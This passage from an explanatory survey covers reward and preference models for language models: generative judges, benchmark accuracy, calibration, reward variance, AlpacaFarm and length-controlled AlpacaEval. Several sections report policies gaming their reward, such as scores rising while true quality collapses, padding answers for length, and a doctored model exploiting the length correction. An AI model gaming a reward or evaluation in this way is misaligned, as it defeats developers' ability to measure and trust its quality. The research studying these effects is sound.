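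Anthropic still uses a constitution in this way. In January 2026, it replaced the constitution's list of separate principles with a long explanation of how it wants its Claude models to behave and why. According to the announcement, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and "rankings of possible responses". Anthropic doesn't specify in the announcement how many rankings go into training or how it weighs them against human comparisons.

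### Judges that write before they score

An untrained judge's written reasoning can be superficial and may apply the wrong standards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Having GPT-4o write its own principles before scoring barely changed its accuracy. Giving it only the principles that had led to correct scores raised its accuracy on difficult chat questions from 76.1% to 77.8%, and the same method raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 from 59.1% to 68.0%. The team therefore set out to train a model to write good principles.

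The result, DeepSeek-GRM, is a version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and any number of answers, writes principles suited to the question, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. In the first stage of training, the team sampled several judgements for each question, discarded those that disagreed with the known preference, along with questions on which every judgement was right, and trained the model to imitate the remaining judgements. For some questions the model also received the correct verdict as a hint, but it then sometimes skipped the analysis. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model gave the preferred answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

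Because the model can write different principles each time, developers can sample many judgements and add up the scores. Adding eight scores from 1 to 10 gives a total between 8 and 80, which makes ties less likely. The team also trained a second preference model to score the judgements, and counted only the better half. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Judgements sampled | All count | Only the better half counts |
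|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the benefit came from the first eight judgements and from filtering. The gain from voting alone is smaller than it looks because sampling adds randomness. A single judgement scored 69.9 when the model always chose the most probable next token.

An ordinary preference model built from the same starting model averaged 68.6. It was better than the judge at predicting one set of human preferences (68.3% against 64.7%) and at recognising correct answers to checkable problems, but much worse on another benchmark. Writing an assessment made the judge's performance more even across tasks but did not improve it on every task.

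Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges to reason at greater length. Given a prompt and two answers, RM-R1 first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and compares the answers against the rubric. For maths and code, it solves the problem itself and checks the answers against its solution. In one example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight and rejected a tidy list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. A version trained only by reinforcement learning left accuracy out of its rubric and chose the list.

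The difference came from an earlier training stage, in which RM-R1 imitated about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning followed, again rewarding only correct verdicts. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 85.8% without training, 89.5% with reinforcement learning alone and 91.4% with the full method.

To find out what the reasoning added, the team trained the same model on the same data to output only the verdict. This version averaged 77.4% across three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. In a separate test with a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy kept improving as the limit on the length of a judgement rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The extra computation could be worthwhile for evaluating a few thousand answers, but it is harder to justify in reinforcement learning, where the judge may have to score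 millions.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Language models that judge between two answers often reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes this to there being only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer to a maths problem, which has many more possible answers. Training that rewards only the verdict also rewards flawed critiques when the verdict is correct.

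Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons given by model judges with those given by people. They broke people's written explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, typically three to seven per comparison, and counted how many appeared among a judge's five main reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. In one comparison of advertisements limited to 100 characters, both models chose the correct answer, but o3 cited the rejected advertisements' excessive length and missing product name, while o3-mini cited the preferred answer's emoji and a heading claiming that it respected the limit.

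Even the best judges matched only about 40% of the human reasons, though a judge can have good reasons that the annotators didn't mention. Training that rewarded only correct verdicts reduced the match from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that merely praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the model was rewarded only if both its verdict and its reasons matched people's, the match rose to 37%.

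A judge that reaches correct verdicts for unsound reasons may also harm the policy trained with it. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each of two generative judges whose accuracy on three benchmarks was nearly identical. The policy improved with the first judge, but with the second its performance on independent tests collapsed while its reward kept rising. On HelpSteer3, 40% of the first judge's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 59% of the second's. A comparison of only two judges can't establish that this difference caused the collapse, since they differed in other ways too.

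Stronger judges did better on this measure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with extended reasoning, gave unsound reasons for 12% and 13% of their correct verdicts, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share, 6%, but Lai and colleagues also used it to write the reference explanations and to decide which reasons matched them.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, proposed a way to train a judge's intermediate steps as well as its verdict. Their judge, STEP-GRM, writes a rubric, decides which answer is better on each criterion or declares a tie, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate model checks the decision on each criterion. This checker is given the two answers and one criterion but not the overall verdict, so it can't copy that verdict. STEP-GRM is rewarded for matching the checker as well as for reaching the right verdict. Reference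 rubrics written by a larger model also guide its training.

The table gives results on HelpSteer3, with reasons drawn from human explanations as the reference.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Criteria matching people's | Correct decisions on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts alone | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Then trained as STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

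When training rewarded only the verdict, the judge's choices improved but its explanations got worse. Its decisions on individual criteria increasingly followed the overall choice instead of supporting it. STEP-GRM's method improved both the choices and the explanations. A policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter version's preferences did slightly better than one trained on those of a Skywork preference model, averaging 48.8% against 47.1% on three measures of win rate. The experiments cover only two small judges from one model family.

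### What AI labels gain and lose

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. A model can also apply a standard more uniformly than a group of people. In MT-Bench, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with its grades of single answers 97% of the time when neither method produced a tie. Bai and colleagues add that a model can be guided by ten principles that anyone can read, instead of tens of thousands of human labels whose combined effect nobody can summarise.

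But a judge's labels can be consistent and still wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Suppose that people are indifferent between answers with and without numbered lists, but a judge prefers lists 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference model trained on the judge's labels will score answers with lists 0.41 higher. Collecting more of these labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the best policy for those scores multiplies the reference policy's odds of using a list by about 58.

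Critics also object that AI labels pass on another model's preferences. Lee and colleagues themselves describe training on such labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and warn that it can transfer and amplify the labelling model's biases. RM-R1 learned from judgements by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and STEP-GRM from a large Qwen model. Human preferences still reach such judges through the training of those larger models, but they come from people whom another company chose and instructed, perhaps for a different purpose.

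The evidence supports using AI for much of the labeling, but with people still involved. Lee and colleagues at Google found that AI labels worked as well as human ones for summaries and helpfulness, but they relied on human raters to compare the finished policies. They also recommend that trained experts set the standard in fields such as medicine and law. Skywork's data cleaning worked far better with human annotators than with language models alone, and Wang and colleagues expect human annotation to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

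## Measuring how well a preference model predicts human choices

A preference model can stand in for people only if it predicts what they would choose, whether its training labels come from people or from another model. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out human comparisons in which the preference model gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%, and no model can reach 100% because people disagree about many pairs and a single prediction can't match both sides.

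### The ceiling set by disagreement

Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of labellers who had helped produce InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, while pairs who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. The team then split its labellers into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had trained on, but only 69.6% of the choices of labellers in the group left out. Nearly three points of accuracy therefore came from learning the preferences of particular labellers.

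A preference model may be able to score higher than 72.4%, even though people agreed with one another no more often than that. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. A perfect predictor always picks the more popular answer, so it matches a random person with probability q. Two random people agree if both pick the more popular answer or both pick the other one, which has probability q² + (1 − q)².

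If every pair is equally contested, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726, where q is the share of people who choose the more popular response. This gives q = 0.836, so the perfect predictor would be right 83.6% of the time. Suppose instead that people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the others, so 45.2% of the pairs must be unanimous. The perfect predictor would be right at those same rates, and so 72.6% of the time overall.

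These two cases are the extremes. If d is q − ½, the predictor's accuracy is the average of ½ + d over all pairs, and the agreement rate is the average of ½ + 2d². An agreement rate of 72.6% means the average of d² is 0.113. The average of d is largest when d is the same for every pair, and smallest when d is either 0 or ½. So the accuracy of InstructGPT's preference models may have been almost the best possible or about 11 points below it. The team would have needed many people's judgements of each pair to find out which.

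The same arithmetic explains how a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Two people's quirks both lower their agreement, while a model that predicts the popular choice adds no quirks of its own. GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's voters more often than they agreed with one another, but this doesn't mean that it judged better than they did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect at Anthropic. Researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and slightly more often with the largest preference model, which had learned from the crowdworkers.

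Accuracy also depends on which comparisons researchers keep. Anthropic dropped those in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, and the InstructGPT team left out ties. Removing close comparisons raises both agreement between people and the accuracy of any decent preference model, so 72% on one dataset may be a better result than 76% on another.

### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while calibration also depends on the size of the gap between the two scores. If a preference model is well calibrated, people choose the higher-scored answer in about 73% of the pairs with a gap of 1, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Doubling every score would leave accuracy unchanged but make the model poorly calibrated, because the formula would then predict 88% for the same pairs.

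Bai, Jones and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by score gap and compared the accuracy in each group with the formula's prediction. Preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning people chose the higher-scored answer a little more often than the formula predicted.

Good calibration helps developers interpret rising scores during training. If a policy's answers typically score 1 point above those of the starting policy, people should prefer them roughly 73% of the time. But this relationship between scores and preferences holds only for the kinds of answers and the range of scores that the researchers tested. The Anthropic team saw it fail when reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher.

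Among pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy also fell as the threshold rose. Good answers are harder to tell apart and were rarer in the training data, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. The preference model therefore becomes less reliable on a policy's answers as the policy improves. This was one reason Anthropic kept collecting comparisons of answers from newer policies, which it updated roughly once a week.

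Average calibration can hide confident mistakes. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's preference model chose the better answer 86% of the time, but it got three comparisons badly wrong. In the worst one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The preference model strongly favoured the fluent answer, possibly because researchers had written both answers and the model had trained only on machine-written ones.

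### What the benchmarks contain

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for comparing preference models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. RM-Bench and RMB followed later that year. RM-Bench also uses pairs, with an emphasis on subtle errors and style, while RMB includes choices among more than two answers.

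These benchmarks mostly reuse prompts from other tests, which may have leaked into training data. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their colleagues took about 70% of the prompts for *RewardBench 2* (June 2025) from users' chatbot conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. The answers come from 20 language models and from people. The table shows how the team identified wrong answers in each of the six domains and how well the best preference model in the paper did.

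| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both judge it inaccurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule that software can check, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | It differs from the majority answer, which a person then checks | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It wrongly complies or wrongly refuses, according to a rubric | 96.7 |
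| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | A researcher judges it incorrect | 81.2 |

In every domain except ties, the preference model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing is correct 25% of the time. This is much harder than choosing between two answers. A model that ranked 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would score the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time.

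The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A preference model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones. The spread matters because a policy trained with a preference model that scored "red" far above "green" would learn to say "red" every time.

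The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in the ties domain counts almost five times as much as one in the focus domain. The model in the table, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork's 2025 series, scores 84.1. Most of the labels come from checks of correctness. This means that differences in taste don't limit the score, but also that a high score is only indirect evidence that a preference model predicts what people choose.

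*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures both, called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compared answers from 20 language models in more than 121 languages. It also has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 answers to each. All 32 come from the same language model, so the right and wrong ones may look very similar. The team dropped prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

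Results differ between the two halves of PPE. A baseline that chooses by response length alone identified the correct answer 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time for code. Nemotron-4, a preference model with 340 billion parameters, averaged 61% and did no better than chance on code. The best preference model, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%.

More specialised benchmarks have followed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists tests for mathematical answers, answers about images and, in Long-form RewardBench, whole documents. In these documents, the position of an error may affect whether a preference model detects it. Other benchmarks, such as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), test whether a preference model can account for the tastes of an individual user.

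### Better models, similar agreement with voters

General language models are now very good at recognising right answers. In June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 on RewardBench 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, both behind the small Skywork model. Gemini was much better at maths, with 89.8 against 77.6, but worse at focus and safety. In February 2026, Lai and colleagues reported scores for newer models on a version of the benchmark split into pairs. GPT-5 led with 93.4%, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 93.1%. These scores are much higher than 84.1 partly because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four.

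Progress in predicting human votes has been far slower. In 2024, the best single judge that Frick and colleagues tested on PPE's votes was GPT-4o, which scored 67.7%. Combining several judges raised this only to 68.6%. In tests by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 69.8%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.7%, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with extended reasoning than without it.

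Disagreement among voters may explain this plateau, but voters may also favour things that a strong model correctly treats as unimportant, in which case better judgement would lower the score. Accuracy on votes can't distinguish between these two explanations, and PPE has only one vote for each pair.

### Does a high score make a useful preference model?

A benchmark is meant to save developers from having to try out every preference model. *RewardBench 2* does this well for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. The team generated 16 answers to each question in seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills, then had each of 113 preference models choose among them. The preference models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. Factuality was the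 most predictive benchmark domain. All the answers came from one policy, a version of the open model Tulu 3, so the correlation may be weaker for other policies.

For reinforcement learning, sharing a starting model with the language model mattered more than the preference model's score. The team trained the same version of Tulu 3 with 17 preference models. Its average over nine tests started at 54.1 and rose to around 60 with any reasonably good preference model of the same lineage. Preference models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct often brought no improvement, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 derive from the same base model. Results were also worse when a preference model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. The team therefore recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring preference model to one's own language model,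 instead of downloading the finished preference model.

Frick and colleagues tested the link to human preferences more directly. They took 8,000 prompts, generated 16 answers to each with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and had nine preference models score them. For each preference model, they paired its top-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one, then trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred answers without reinforcement learning. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The table gives the policies' ratings, which have a margin of error of about 10 points.

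| Preference model that scored the answers | Policy's rating |
|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 1216 |
| Athene, 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 1189 |
| None (Llama without further training) | 1178 |
| Skywork, 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork, 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 1172 |

The best policy would beat the original Llama in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine preference models, including the largest, brought no improvement. All nine were popular and had done well on the original RewardBench, but among them, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower ratings.

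Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues also checked whether each preference model ranked the 20 language models in PPE in the same order as voters did. Agreement on the ranking predicted almost nothing about training, probably because a ranking averages over thousands of answers, whereas training depends on individual choices. Accuracy in a preference model's weaker categories, such as maths or hard prompts, was slightly more predictive than its average accuracy. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the preference model is weak.

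With only nine preference models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95. The experiment also used only one policy and trained it on a fixed set of its early answers, so there was little chance for new kinds of answers with undeservedly high scores to emerge.

### Why the spread of scores matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee good training. The preference model also has to give clearly different scores to the answers that the policy is likely to produce. The paper measures this by reward variance, the variance of the scores of answers drawn from the policy for the same prompt.

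Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time. One preference model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both models rank the answers correctly. But reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average score. The better answer exceeds that average by 0.01 with the first model and by 0.5 with the second, so training with the first starts 50 times more slowly.

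Developers can rescale scores, and Razin and colleagues put all their preference models on a common scale before comparing them, but this doesn't solve the whole problem. A preference model may spread its scores widely over answers in general but give similar scores to the answers that a particular policy tends to produce. A policy that tends to produce other answers might learn quickly from the same preference model. The best preference model can therefore depend on the policy, so no single ranking can be right for all policies.

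The researchers prove that the minimum time for a policy to improve by a given amount grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. They also show, for a simplified policy, that an almost entirely inaccurate preference model can improve the policy more than a perfect one for a while. If the inaccurate model gives one excellent answer a high score and ranks all the others wrongly, the policy still quickly learns to give the excellent answer. These results don't apply to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores and always does best with a perfectly accurate preference model. This may partly explain why accuracy benchmarks predict the results of best-of-n sampling much better than those of reinforcement learning.

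To test the theory, the team needed to know the true quality of every answer. They used scores from the preference model ArmoRM as the gold reward, which is the score an experiment treats as true human preference. They then trained five preference models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy's own answers and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. A sixth preference model ranked every answer exactly as the gold reward did, but its scores were closer together.

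| Share of training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment included the squeezed model, which was designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Early in training, one of the imperfect preference models even improved the policy faster than the gold reward did, since the gold reward had a variance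 of only 0.26. With longer training on the imperfect models, their inaccuracy meant that the gold reward levelled off sooner or could start to fall.

The table also shows that a benchmark of other models' answers can mislead. Of the first five preference models, the one trained only on the policy's own answers was the best at judging those answers but the worst at judging the answers in UltraFeedback, so a developer who relied on such a benchmark would have rejected it.

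However, high variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with four public preference models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but the gold reward didn't rise to match.

Shang and colleagues, an overlapping team, accounted for the policy in their harm-weighted versions of accuracy. One version does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average, because training generally makes such answers less likely anyway. When the team trained four small policies with 13 preference models each, this measure's correlation with the policies' gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted the gains much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. The survey *Reward Modeling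 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the relationship between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy as poorly understood.

### Do larger preference models train better policies?

Varying a single property of the preference model can show what a benchmark misses. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia varied size. They trained preference models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 pairs, all starting from Qwen2.5 language models. The models scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on RewardBench. The team then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

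The differences in training were larger than expected from those scores. After the team corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter preference model produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts whose answers are scored by an LLM judge. It also raised accuracy on a maths competition by about 3% compared with the smallest preference model, though results on code hardly differed. The policy trained with the smallest model increased its score mainly by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard result dropped substantially after the style correction. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest model.

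Training was also more prone to collapse with smaller preference models. The team extended stable training with the smallest one from 350 steps to 950 by adding a KL penalty, limiting extreme scores and changing how the algorithm averaged its updates. Training with the largest preference model required none of these measures.

OpenAI's early experiments with InstructGPT found no such benefit from size, and the 340-billion-parameter model came last in the PPE experiment. The Nvidia result may therefore not hold for preference models that differ in more than size. The Nvidia team still used RewardBench to choose its preference models, because low scores usually led to poor policies. But it found that above a score of 90, a higher score often didn't improve the policy further, and that how easily a policy could exploit the preference model mattered more.

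## Using preference models to compare and rank language models

OpenAI's InstructGPT team used its preference model's scores to choose an imitation-trained model and an introductory text for GPT-3. The imitation-trained model was overfitting after one pass through the data by the usual measure, how well a model predicts held-out text, but the team trained it for 16 passes because the scores and people's ratings both kept improving. The team also made two rival models by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, and used the scores to choose which versions to test.

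Human labellers made the most important comparisons. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the introductory text. The preference model's scores would have been unreliable for these comparisons because InstructGPT was trained to raise them. It was safer to use the scores to choose which version of each competing model to test, because those models had not been trained on the scores and any advantage from choosing the highest-scoring version would favour them over InstructGPT.

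### What a win rate measures

The 85% is a win rate, the share of prompts on which people or a judge prefer one model's answer to a reference model's. Two equally good models each have a win rate of 50% against the other. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reference model, since almost any model does well against a weak one.

Different ways of summarising a preference model's scores can rank two language models differently. Suppose model A's answer scores 0.1 higher than model B's on nine prompts and 2 lower on the tenth. Counting wins puts A ahead with a win rate of 90%, but averaging the scores puts B ahead. Averaging the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a win rate of 48%, because a lead of 0.1 makes A's answer only slightly more likely to be preferred.

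Win rates also vary by chance. With 805 prompts, a common number in the work described below, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Two models tested separately against the same reference need to differ by about 5 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Simulated raters in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which language models replace human raters in both training and evaluation. They wanted researchers to test training methods cheaply and pay for human comparisons only once a method looked promising.

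The simulator has 13 raters. Each is a general language model with its own prompt, and the prompts differ in format, in the examples they contain and in how many pairs the model judges at once. When the raters label training data, the simulator also reverses 25% of their choices at random, to imitate how inconsistent individual people are. This noise moves every win rate halfway to 50%, so a true 70% becomes 60%. The team left it out of evaluation because it doesn't change the order of the models.

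To check the simulated raters against people, the team hired 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. Their comparisons cost about $300 per thousand, versus $12 for the simulated raters used in evaluation. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%).

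The team mainly tested whether the simulator could predict which training methods would work with human feedback. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that had learned to imitate 10,000 example answers. They ran each method twice, first on simulated labels with simulated raters evaluating the result, then on human comparisons with people evaluating it. The table gives win rates against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. Asterisks mark four models that the team included but hadn't trained.

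| Model or method | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Imitating the best of many answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
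| text-davinci-001* | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA without further training* | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the four outside models. They differ only in the order of two adjacent pairs: ChatGPT and PPO, and the two models that imitated examples.

The win rates themselves match less well. For the outside models, where only the raters differ between the columns, the figures are 5 to 9 points apart, and neither column is consistently higher. The simulated raters also put PPO behind the reference model, while people put it ahead. A high rank correlation is easy to achieve when the models range from GPT-4 to an untrained LLaMA, and it doesn't make any single win rate trustworthy.

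### Why a noisier rater made a better simulator

The team could have used a single GPT-4 rater instead of a pool of 13 noisy ones. With the best prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 68% of the time, more often than the pool did. But its labels were far more consistent than people's. When the researchers compared one label with the majority of three others from the same source, it differed 35% of the time for people and 10% for GPT-4. The pool was closer to people, at 26% without the random reversals and 43% with them.

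This consistency hid the effects of over-optimisation. The team optimised policies increasingly hard against a preference model and tracked their win rates. With human labels, and with labels from the noisy pool, win rates rose to a peak and then fell while the preference model's scores kept rising. When GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, win rates never fell. Taking the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human data. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have concluded that policies can withstand far more optimisation than they can with human data.

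The team's explanation is that inconsistent labels make the preference model less accurate, which leaves the policy more errors to exploit. In a further experiment, overoptimisation was strongest when the team combined the 13 raters with the random reversals, though the reversals alone seemed to cause some.

The consistent rater was better for training a model that people will use. In human evaluations, the policy trained on GPT-4's labels had a win rate of 50%. The policy trained on the noisy pool's labels had a win rate of 43%, slightly below the 44% of the model it started from. Training on human comparisons still gave the best result, 55%. Realistically noisy labels are therefore more useful for predicting how a method will behave with human data, and clean labels for training a good policy. Dubois, Li and colleagues tested this only on a small model answering fairly simple, single requests.

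### Removing the effect of length

AlpacaFarm's evaluation grew into AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that uses the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the reference answers and acts as the judge. For each instruction, it gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the reference. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The designers did not correct for length at first, because people also liked longer answers. This became a weakness once developers were competing for places on the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of length by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers. The model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

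Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = σ(M + φ × tanh(d) + I)

Here σ is the logistic function, M is the general difference between the two models, and I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The middle term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from additional length. After fitting the regression, the researchers set d to zero and recalculate the win rate.

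For example, suppose two models are equally good, so M and I are both zero, φ is 0.8, and the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer. The uncorrected win rate is σ(0.8 × 0.76), or 65%. Setting d to zero gives the corrected rate, 50%. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, because a model scores 50% against itself and swapping two models would change a 60% win rate to 40%.

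This correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could still explain the improvement (p = 0.07).

The models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences. One of them, a version of Mistral that Snorkel had trained with a small preference model called PairRM, fell eight places. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus, which rose five places. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues suggest that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers, perhaps because AlpacaEval was a convenient target.

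Developers can exploit the new formula too. One trick is to cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the reference answers and about as long. The regression then attributes the defeats to length. This raised a doctored GPT-4's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length brought it down to 12.2%. Ordinary instructions about length also have some effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

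The method also removes any deserved credit for length, so a model that gives a long explanation when a question needs one may lose part of its advantage.

### Why more proxy labels don't help

A regression can remove only the biases that someone has identified and measured, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't reduce the rest. Suppose a judge gives a model a 60% win rate on 10,000 prompts, but the true rate, based on human judgments, is 54%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is 59% to 61% and excludes the true rate. A million prompts would narrow the interval to within 0.1 points of 60%, but the estimate would still be six points too high. Averaging several judges helps only if their errors cancel, which won't happen for errors caused by length if all the judges favor long answers.

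Even a judge that usually agrees with people can rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of the answers may misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 80% agreement, one model's score could be 20 points too high and another's 20 points too low, so only a true gap of more than 40 points would guarantee the right order. To guarantee the order of models two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

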